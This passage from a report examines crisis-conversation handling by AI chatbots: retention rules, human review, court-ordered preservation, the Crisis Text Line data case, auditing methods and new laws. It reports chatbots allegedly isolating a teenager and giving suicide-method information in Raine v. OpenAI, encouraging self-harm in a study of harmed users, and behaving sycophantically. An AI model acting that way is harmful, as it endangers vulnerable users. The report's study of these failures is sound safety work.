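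Anyone who obtained the account-linked flags from the example would have a list of 11,335 people the company suspected of being in crisis. Most of them would have been flagged wrongly, and they would struggle to prove it without the text of their conversations.

Using the same mark for crisis flags and ordinary training opt-outs, as suggested earlier, hides much of this. Suppose 30% of the million users have opted out and are as likely as other users to be in crisis. About 308,000 people would then carry the mark, of whom about 1,400 would be in crisis. A snooper who found the mark on Tomas's account could infer about a 0.5% chance that Tomas was in crisis, compared with 12% from a separate crisis flag.

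### How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep conversations

The standard deletion period at OpenAI and Anthropic is 30 days, but it starts only when the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that regular chats stay in the account until then, and that archiving a chat does not shorten the period. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from the user's history immediately and from its own storage within 30 days.

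| What the company holds | Company | How long |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted chat | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| A temporary chat | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| A file saved separately from its chat | OpenAI | Until the user deletes the file |
| A deleted chat | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| De-identified chats used for training, if the user allows it | Anthropic | Up to 5 years |
| Data connected with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Anthropic | 5 years |
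| A chat flagged as violating the usage policy | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores for such a chat | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |

Both companies make exceptions for legal obligations. OpenAI also makes one for security, besides the one for de-identified chats mentioned earlier.

If Tomas had asked ChatGPT to save a list of people to call as a file, the file would stay in his account after he deleted the chat. If he had pressed thumbs-up on a response from Claude, Anthropic would keep the associated data for five years. Deletion can also hurt users, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a deleted chat if someone later wants to show it to a therapist.

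Anthropic's two-year and seven-year retention limits are still in force, but they apply when its automated systems flag a chat "as violating our Usage Policy". Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not in itself a violation, so a crisis cue alone should not trigger these limits. They could apply if the person also asked for something the policy forbids, or if the systems flagged the chat by mistake. Anthropic does not mention crisis cues in its retention rules, and does not say how long it keeps scores from the classifier used for its helpline banner.

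Under an earlier, broader version of the page, Anthropic could keep any consumer prompt flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years, and it kept safety scores from all products for seven years. Those would have included scores from a crisis classifier. Under the current rules, a flagged chat's score can still be kept five years longer than its text. During that time, nobody could check a disputed score against what the person wrote.

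### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. It logs every access. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media in September, draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe people reading users' chats for that last reason, to improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors do this work. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate several versions of ChatGPT's reply from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation confidential.

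The contractors do not see usernames, and the chats go through Privacy Filter first. However, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a summary of the user's memories appears above the prompt and sometimes indicates where the person may live. If ChatGPT had saved a memory that Tomas felt like a burden to his family, a contractor rating its answer to his spreadsheet question might see it.

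One reason to let people read these chats is that they may notice flattery that users reward with a thumbs-up, and the project aims in part to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that this work is separate from the manual checks for people who may be about to hurt someone. An operator could therefore keep flagged conversations away from reviewers who rate style and still let trained safety staff open them.

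When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users about the practice, the company did not answer directly, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Two days after the report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that the company had misled them about how private their conversations were (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Other companies also use human reviewers. Constantin reports that Anthropic confirmed people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting, after account identifiers are removed, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that contractors working on personalisation may access some of it. Removing names would defeat the purpose of some of that work, because a reviewer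 must know something about a person to judge whether a reply suits them.

### The court order that overrode deletion

A court order can prevent a company from deleting conversations it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output preserved as possible evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* dates the resulting preservation order to 13 May 2025. VentureBeat reported that, from mid-May, OpenAI kept deleted and temporary chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days. Some users were angry to discover this.

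The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered most business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface. Customers with Zero Data Retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text. That June, OpenAI had to keep what people confided even in temporary chats, the most private setting the consumer product offered.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited team could access, and only for legal purposes. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

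The publishers had meanwhile asked for a sample of older logs. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI first offered 20 million conversations, then proposed to search them and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court rejected that proposal because unrelated conversations could also show whether ChatGPT's output competes with journalism. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for all 20 million. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but considered them protected by the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

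The sample therefore did not exclude crisis conversations. OpenAI has estimated that one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts. If the same share applied to conversations, about 10,000 of the 20 million would contain such signs. This is only a rough guide, since a conversation can contain many messages.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the ruling. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

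Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that later in the dispute, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. In August 2026, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). An operator that plans to quickly delete crisis conversations needs a written deletion schedule from the start, because deleting them after a lawsuit begins can look like destroying evidence.

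### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

The best-known dispute over reusing crisis conversations involved Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in the United States with volunteer counsellors by text message and is one of the services in Claude's helpline banner. From 2016, it let approved academic researchers study conversations with identifying details removed. On its website, it promised never to share the data for commercial use, adding "Never ever ever."

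Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, reports that the promise had gone from the website by the end of July 2017. A for-profit company, Loris.ai, was formed that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the de-identified transcripts. The same person was chief executive of both organisations. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the service, and his commentary was not peer reviewed, but he cites archived web pages and public records.

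Loris used the conversations, which could include texts about wanting to die, to build customer service software. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the software was meant to help agents understand the sentiment in customers' chats.

Crisis Text Line argued that texters had consented because it sent them a link to its terms of service before each conversation. The disclosure was 50 paragraphs long, according to the student newspaper The Waltonian, and Silicon Republic reported doubts about whether people had understood what they were agreeing to. Reierson adds that the terms gave the organisation broad control over the data for any purpose, that some texters were children, and that until October 2022 volunteers had no separate terms covering their half of the conversations.

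Politico made the arrangement widely known on 28 January 2022. Three days later, Carr (2022), a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to both organisations asking them to stop, citing concerns about consent and whether someone could link the texts to a particular person. Crisis Text Line ended the agreement the same day. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, a founding board member wrote that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data, and that none had been shared since a change of leadership.

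Crisis Text Line defended itself by pointing out that the data was anonymous and secure. Many critics thought better anonymisation would not have solved the problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had supported the charity's work on scrubbed data for academic research, but it considered commercial use of such intimate messages unethical, however thoroughly they were processed (EPIC, 2022). Porcaro (2022), in *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, asks readers to imagine texting the line and being told that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a business tool.

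An operator can apply that test to its own consent request by stating the intended use in one sentence and asking whether it would surprise a person in crisis. It should also store the permitted use with the data, as in Tomas's record, and ask the person again before adding another use. If it can no longer reach the person, the original limit should stand.

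## How can harm be found when conversations are not kept?

An operator that deletes crisis conversations protects them from leaks, curious staff and court orders, but also destroys the best evidence of what its chatbot said to people in danger. Other methods can recover some of that evidence, though they find common faults much more easily than a single bad reply.

### What disappears with the transcripts

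Suppose Tomas's operator deletes every chat overnight. A reply that encourages suicidal thinking may be so rare that staff would have to read thousands of crisis conversations to find one, and the nightly deletion prevents them from collecting that many.

Slow deterioration is also hard to see, because someone has to compare sessions to notice it. A clinician might approve every reply Tomas got on each of his three evenings, even if over that time he had stopped mentioning friends and begun to treat the chatbot as his only confidant.

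If a user's conversation is not kept and his sister complains a month later, nobody can check what the chatbot told him. Staff also can't tell whether the detector, the approved crisis message or the model's own wording was at fault.

Keeping all the flagged sessions would help with these problems but would not reveal the crises the detector missed, which came to 150 a week in the earlier example of 1,000,000 weekly users.

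### How many conversations someone has to read

Suppose that one crisis session in 1,000 contains a harmful reply (an invented rate). The chance that n crisis sessions include at least one such reply is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 95% at n = 2,995. Only about 12% of the flags in the earlier example were real crises, so reviewers would need about 25,000 flagged sessions to get 2,995 real ones. The detector flags 11,335 users a week. If each has one flagged session and the operator keeps them all, it will have enough in just over two weeks. If it keeps a random 1%, it will need more than four years, during which about 300 people whose crises the detector had caught would have received a harmful reply.

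The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that reviewers recognise every harmful reply, but neither assumption is quite true. A bad update can harm many people in one week and nobody the next, and ten sessions with one person provide less information than ten sessions with different people. If reviewers recognise only 70% of harmful replies, they need about 36,000 flagged sessions.

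Measuring the rate takes far more data than finding one example. If an update halved the rate to one in 2,000, the operator would need about 47,000 real crisis sessions for each version to detect the improvement reliably, by the formula used earlier for the referral trials. The detector catches 1,350 crises a week, so collecting that many would take about 35 weeks per version even if the operator deleted nothing.

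### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues shows what an operator can learn when it has the text of conversations. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. Ash has two layers of protection. Its conversational model, trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and expert annotations, can offer crisis resources in its replies. Separately, a fast classifier picks out messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks them. If the slower model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner.

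The team sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Another language model, the judge, checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations the judge had selected but the classifier had not flagged, and a third settled disagreements.

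| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed to select a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations selected by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as containing risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Of these, nobody gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

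All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm but didn't mention a crisis line. That user had received crisis resources a week before the session and a reminder three days after it. The reviewers could know this only because they had records of the other sessions.

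The researchers calculated a miss rate of 0.38% by dividing the three failures by the 800 conversations the judge had selected. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations, and they did not review another 456 because the classifier had already flagged them. The failure rate was 3.8% among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many cases the classifier missed by itself. If all 456 conversations it flagged were real cases, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%, and it missed a larger share if some were false alarms. Ash's own replies made up for nearly all of these misses. One of the missed conversations came from the user with the private code of symbols and colours, which Ash interpreted correctly but the classifier did not.

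No psychologist read the other 19,200 conversations, so the researchers call 0.38% a lower bound. If someone had read a random 300 of them and found no failures, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1%, or 192 conversations, were failures. Because the selection rule was stricter in December, the fall from three failures to none is not evidence of improvement. A conversation counted as a failure only if the person received no crisis resources, so a harmful reply with a helpline banner beside it would have counted as a success.

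The team also ran Ash's conversational model, without the classifier, on published test sets. One included ten prompts about self-harm and suicide, and the team ran each prompt 100 times. A language model rated 0.4% of Ash's replies harmful, and 10% after a follow-up message that claimed an innocent purpose. Three GPT-5-series models gave harmful replies to between 12% and 44% of the original prompts. Two other test sets were so easy that every model scored about 99% or higher.

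Stamatis and colleagues concluded that failure rates were much higher on test sets than in real use. The comparison is weakened by a difference in what was measured. The test prompts were designed to extract dangerous information, while the audit checked whether people at risk received crisis resources, so Ash could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What the substitutes can find

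An operator that won't keep conversations for long has several other ways to look for harm.

| Method | A rare bad reply | Slow deterioration | The cause of a known incident | A crisis the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping conversations by topic | Rarely | Not if it treats each chat separately | No | If many similar ones occur |
| Private counters | No | Only as a shift in averages | May date a technical fault | No |
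| Short review window | With enough readers | Only within the window | If the report comes in time | If reviewers also read unflagged chats |
| Random unflagged sessions | Rarely | No | No | Slowly |
| Consenting panel | If it is very large | Yes | For its members | Yes |
| User and family reports | If someone recognises it | Sometimes | If a copy survives | Sometimes |
| Simulated patients | If the simulation triggers it | Only if sessions are linked | Sometimes, by re-creating it | Only ones like those simulated |

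### Clio and the limits of grouping

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study Claude conversations without having people read them. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and another model gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the original topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

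Clio can also help find harmful conversations that a detector misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for groups that scored high but that Anthropic's safety classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in one group about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. The same comparison might reveal a group of job seekers like Tomas, whose remarks about being a burden never trigger the crisis detector.

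Rare harm is much harder to find this way. At the invented rates, the million-user service would produce about 1.5 harmful crisis replies a week. If Clio required at least 50 conversations in a group, the service would take about 33 weeks to produce enough harmful replies, and they would form a group only if they were similar. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

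When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This version is the best at finding rare harm, but it is much less private than the one used for published research.

Slow deterioration is also hard to detect because it can span many conversations. When Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study disempowerment, privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. If a person had become a little more deluded in each of 20 conversations, the analysis would have treated those conversations as unrelated.

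The results can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Some questions worked well on a public dataset, where the researchers could check the answers, but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, where they couldn't.

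The summaries may not be fully private either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65% of synthetic target chats in a local copy of Clio.

Clio also needs the text to exist when it runs. An operator could run it just before the scheduled deletion and keep only the summaries.

### Counters with differential privacy

A counter can record how many people saw the crisis banner or tapped the helpline number without storing what they wrote. Differential privacy adds random noise to such figures so that they reveal very little about any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let M be the procedure that produces the published result, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

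P[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) in E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published result would be almost as likely if Tomas's conversation had never been in the data. For a count that includes each person at most once, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14 people. The operator would easily notice if the example's 11,335 weekly flags fell to 8,000 after a faulty update, but would miss one or two harmful replies. The privacy loss also adds up over repeated reports. Someone counted every week for a year has a total ε of 5.2, which is a much weaker guarantee (e^5.2 is about 181).

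Urania, by Liu and colleagues, applies the same idea to grouping conversations. It adds noise to the size of each group, drops groups that appear too small, and has a language model choose up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. It then adds noise to the keyword counts and writes summaries from the most common keywords. This gives a formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks, but a new euphemism for suicide would not appear in the summaries unless someone had already put it on the list. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it protects Tomas less well if he has three conversations.

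### Reading conversations before deleting them

A short review window lets clinicians read real text while limiting how much a leak could expose. The main drawback is the staff time required. If each review takes 10 minutes (an invented figure), reading the 25,000 flagged sessions from the earlier calculation would take about 4,200 hours. A second automated check that raised precision to 45%, as in the earlier example, would cut this to about 1,100 hours. Reviewers could then write up any fault they found and let the transcript expire.

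Complaints often come after a short retention period has ended. Months after Sophie Rottenberg died, a friend found her ChatGPT conversations. An operator can preserve a person's remaining sessions as soon as someone reports a problem, but it can't recover those it has already deleted.

Reviewers also need to read some unflagged sessions. Choosing them at random is a very slow way to find missed crises, since only about one unflagged user in 6,600 was in crisis. Stamatis and colleagues used a judge to narrow the search, and an operator could do the same before deletion. If a judge found half of the 150 missed crises and wrongly selected 0.1% of the other unflagged users (both rates are invented), about one selected user in 14 would be a missed crisis. The operator should still have people read some sessions that neither the judge nor the detector selected, because both may miss the same kinds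 of message.

To find slow deterioration, an operator should sample people instead of separate sessions. Suppose someone has 100 sessions over several months. If the operator keeps a random 1% of all sessions, it will keep one of that person's on average, with a 37% chance of keeping none. If it keeps every session from 1% of users, it stores about the same amount of text but can follow each of those users over time. Sampling by user is much more intrusive for the people selected, so the operator should ask them first.

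### Panels of consenting users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chats of 19 people from users or family members who reported psychological harm. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. These long histories let the researchers see how delusions and attachments to the chatbot developed. Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, though this does not show that the romance caused people to keep talking.

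The team confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The 9.9% rate is about 100 times the invented rate used above. It does not estimate the risk to ordinary users, since people joined the study because a chatbot had harmed them or a relative.

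Having the text also let the researchers correct their software's mistakes. A language model had labelled 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. The researchers read them and rejected 51, which a system that kept only counts would have included in its total.

A panel of ordinary users recruited in advance would be more representative, but few of its members would be in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a panel of 10,000 would include about 15 people in crisis each week. If each had one crisis session, collecting 2,995 sessions would take almost four years. People who agree to share their chats may also use the chatbot differently from those who refuse. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies also share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities.

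### What users and families report

A user or relative can report harm that no detector was designed to find, but the studies of ratings suggest that people who don't recognise the harm are unlikely to complain.

Positive feedback can also leave out what staff need to know. In the third failure in the Ash audit, the user left a comment praising the chatbot and saying the urge to self-harm had passed. The conversation may well have helped, but staff who saw only the comment would not have known that Ash had failed to mention a crisis line.

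A report of harm is much more useful if it includes the conversation. An operator that stores nothing could still let users save a copy on their own device and attach it to a complaint. Users would then decide whether to keep a record, but a family could use the chats to investigate a death only if the person had saved them and left them accessible.

### Simulated patients

Simulations can test a chatbot without using anyone's private conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. A language model plays 100 fictional users who differ in age, history, isolation and openness about their distress. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The recommended test runs two conversations per fictional user, each up to 30 turns long.

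A second language model judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI. It answers up to 35 questions, nearly all yes or no, starting with the most serious faults in each area, so staff can see which fault lowered a rating. The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, with a score of at least 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

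One test costs about $220 and includes 180 conversations with characters at risk. If one such conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a single test has only about a 16% chance of catching a failure. Seventeen tests would raise that chance to 95% and cost about $3,700, far less than having clinicians read 25,000 real sessions. But this assumes that simulated users trigger the same failures as real ones, and repeated tests with the same 100 characters may keep missing the same problem.

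*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, reports that clinicians found simulated users usually showed the intended level of suicide risk but matched the intended level of openness in only a minority of conversations. Most mismatches were off by just one category, but a simulated user who stated suicidal thoughts plainly instead of hinting at them as intended would make the test too easy.

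VERA-MH is only in English, and its characters mainly reflect people in the United States. It evaluates each conversation separately, so it cannot show what happens to someone over several weeks. It also tests only the chatbot's text, not banners or human escalation, so a company with good replies could pass even if its helpline button was broken.

Staff can also use simulations to investigate a complaint, by writing a character based on the report and running it many times against the same model and policy version. If the problem recurs, they can work on a fix. If it doesn't, the real conversation may have contained a detail that nobody reported.

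### What stored chats contributed to Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family found thousands of chat logs after his death, according to the AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025). His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and given him information about suicide methods. They also alleged that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune (2025).

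The complaint draws on both the conversations and OpenAI's moderation records. As quoted by Tech Policy Press, it alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50%. If these figures are right, the detector repeatedly flagged the danger, and the main question is why this did not lead to more effective action. Without the moderation records, an investigator could easily assume that the detector had missed the crisis.

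OpenAI uses the same chat history in its defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a November 2025 filing that a full reading shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. It pointed out that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Both sides can cite real messages, so the transcript alone can't establish what caused his death, but a court can use it to check whether either side has quoted selectively.

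The family later amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed safeguards that would have kept ChatGPT from engaging in conversations about self-harm (Ostrovsky, 2025). *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the plaintiffs' case, cites OpenAI's policy documents as evidence. A transcript can show that the replies changed, but a dated policy history is better evidence of whether the company changed its rules.

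The minimal record suggested for Tomas would keep some of this evidence without his words. But it has no account number, so 377 flags from one person would look the same as one flag each from 377 people. To notice repeated danger, an operator would have to link each person's records for a limited time, which would create the kind of sensitive health record that the minimal design avoids.

Courts may examine such records in more cases. Moore and colleagues count seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including dependency, delusions and suicide. In an earlier suit against the companion app Character.AI, the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That decision did not establish that the allegations were true.

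### Reaching someone during the crisis

Storing a conversation can help staff prevent the next failure, but it helps the person in danger only if someone acts in time. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They asked that ChatGPT automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. Ending the chat might prevent a harmful reply, but it would not bring anyone to help, and it could leave the person feeling rejected.

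Live escalation means bringing in a person while the crisis is happening. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature, described earlier, is one example. A reviewer needs the conversation for an hour or so, and the operator could delete it once the case is closed. But then nobody could later check whether the reviewer was right to send or withhold a notice.

Escalation requires enough staff at every hour. The example's 11,335 weekly flags come to about 67 an hour. If each takes 10 minutes to review, about 11 reviewers would have to be working at any time. A second automated check could reduce this to about three reviewers, but it would also discard flags for a few real crises before anyone saw them. These figures are for a service with a million users, and ChatGPT has about 900 times as many.

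An operator can test escalation without keeping real conversations. Staff could simulate crises from test accounts at different hours, including overnight, and measure how long a reviewer takes to respond. They could also name a colleague as the trusted contact and check that the notice arrives and that the colleague understands what to do.

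## What do laws and regulators require?

No law in China, California or New York explicitly requires a do-not-learn flag or a fixed crisis message. China comes closest to requiring a flag, because it bars companion services from training models on sensitive chat data without the user's separate consent. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service but let the operator choose the wording. From July 2027, California will require operators to keep some children's conversations that they might otherwise have good reason to delete.

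| Law | Status in October 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 | Training data, crisis intervention, safety assessments |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Detecting a crisis and referring the user |
| California's SB 243 | Signed 13 October 2025; annual reports start 1 July 2027 | Crisis protocol and counts of referrals |
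| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Children's safety, data and records |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | Enacted March 2026; take effect 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocols and limits on companion chatbots |

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). The laws in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on 1 July 2027 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

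### Would these laws cover Tomas's chatbot?

Tomas opened a general-purpose chatbot to shorten a cover letter, so a law on companion chatbots may not apply. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not provide such interaction. Tomas's session looks like ordinary use of a work assistant for the first dozen messages, but not for the next fifty minutes.

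California's definition is broader. SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general chatbot with memory could easily fit this definition, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion. An operator can avoid having to decide which of its products the law covers by running the same crisis protocol in all of them. This would also cover products such as writing assistants, where people also disclose suicidal thoughts.

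### Rules on learning from the conversation

City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of China's measures. Article 16 requires that users be able to copy and delete their chat history. It also bars providers from training models on chat data that is sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it. China's data protection law treats health information as sensitive, so a statement about suicidal thoughts would probably qualify.

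Unlike a do-not-learn flag, Article 16 applies to the data whether or not a detector found it. In the earlier example, the detector missed 150 of 1,500 people in crisis. Training on those 150 people's disclosures without separate consent would still appear to break the rule. This is a strong reason for a Chinese provider to keep conversations out of training by default.

The rule has no exception for safety classifiers, but Article 13 requires providers to recognise users in danger, which is easier with a detector trained on real crisis conversations. The rule appears to allow both sources suggested earlier, clinicians' examples and chats from users who consent after the crisis.

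Article 16 also covers only training, so it does not clearly stop a company from choosing between two models by comparing how long distressed users stayed. Other articles address this more directly by barring providers from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent, and from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. A company could still argue that longer sessions were a sign of quality rather than dependence.

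Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), forbids operators to use a child's personal information from the chatbot except as necessary for a few purposes, including providing the requested service, protecting safety and complying with the law. Training a general model on a child's crisis conversations would be hard to justify as necessary to provide the service. Training a crisis detector might count as protecting safety, but the provision is not in force, so no court has ruled on this.

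The same law requires a chatbot's persistent memory to be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. Information needed to keep the child safe does not count as persistent memory. An operator could therefore discard details about a child's hobbies after each session and still keep a short safety summary like the ones OpenAI introduced in 2026.

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Storing and analysing data both count as processing, so an operator needs a legal basis for running a crisis detector and saving its score, as well as for training. A flag showing that the company suspected someone was suicidal is probably health data, even if the detector was wrong.

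In the United States, a company's own promise can create a legal duty, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete models built from users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about face recognition and deleting their data. In 2023 it banned BetterHelp, an online counselling service, from sharing health data for advertising and required it to pay $7.8 million.

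Neither case involved a chatbot, but they suggest that if an operator promises to keep crisis conversations out of training and then uses them, the FTC might order it to destroy the resulting model. Given the limits of unlearning, the operator would probably have to retrain. The FTC also opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks that several companies' chatbots pose to children, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, but an inquiry imposes no such duty.

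### Rules on the reply

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details on their websites. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot must show a notice referring them to a service such as a hotline. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such expressions, including a referral. It gives the 988 line as an example but does not require that number or any specific wording.

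A fixed banner next to the model's reply, a scripted message, or a generated reply that reliably includes a crisis service could each meet the referral requirement in both states. The laws therefore do not settle which of the designs described earlier an operator should use. A chatbot would still be giving Tomas a referral if it kept sending him the same number after he said nobody had answered.

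It is also unclear how openly a user has to speak before the duty begins. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that New York does not define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what efforts are reasonable beyond making a referral. Tomas's later statement about suicide clearly counts, but his remark about his family may not. An operator that used only a list of obvious words might struggle to defend its efforts as reasonable, now that published tests show how much better other detectors perform.

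New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. Under this definition, a detector built only to find suicidal thinking would not cover everything New York requires. All three failures in the audit of the Ash chatbot involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

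Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes the newer Oregon and Washington laws as more detailed than California's SB 243, with limits on techniques for keeping users engaged. Oregon requires chatbots to interrupt the conversation to make a crisis referral, which may rule out a small banner that a user could scroll past. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* explains that Washington's protocol must identify eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, so its subject matter would include a conversation like Tessa's exchange about not eating.

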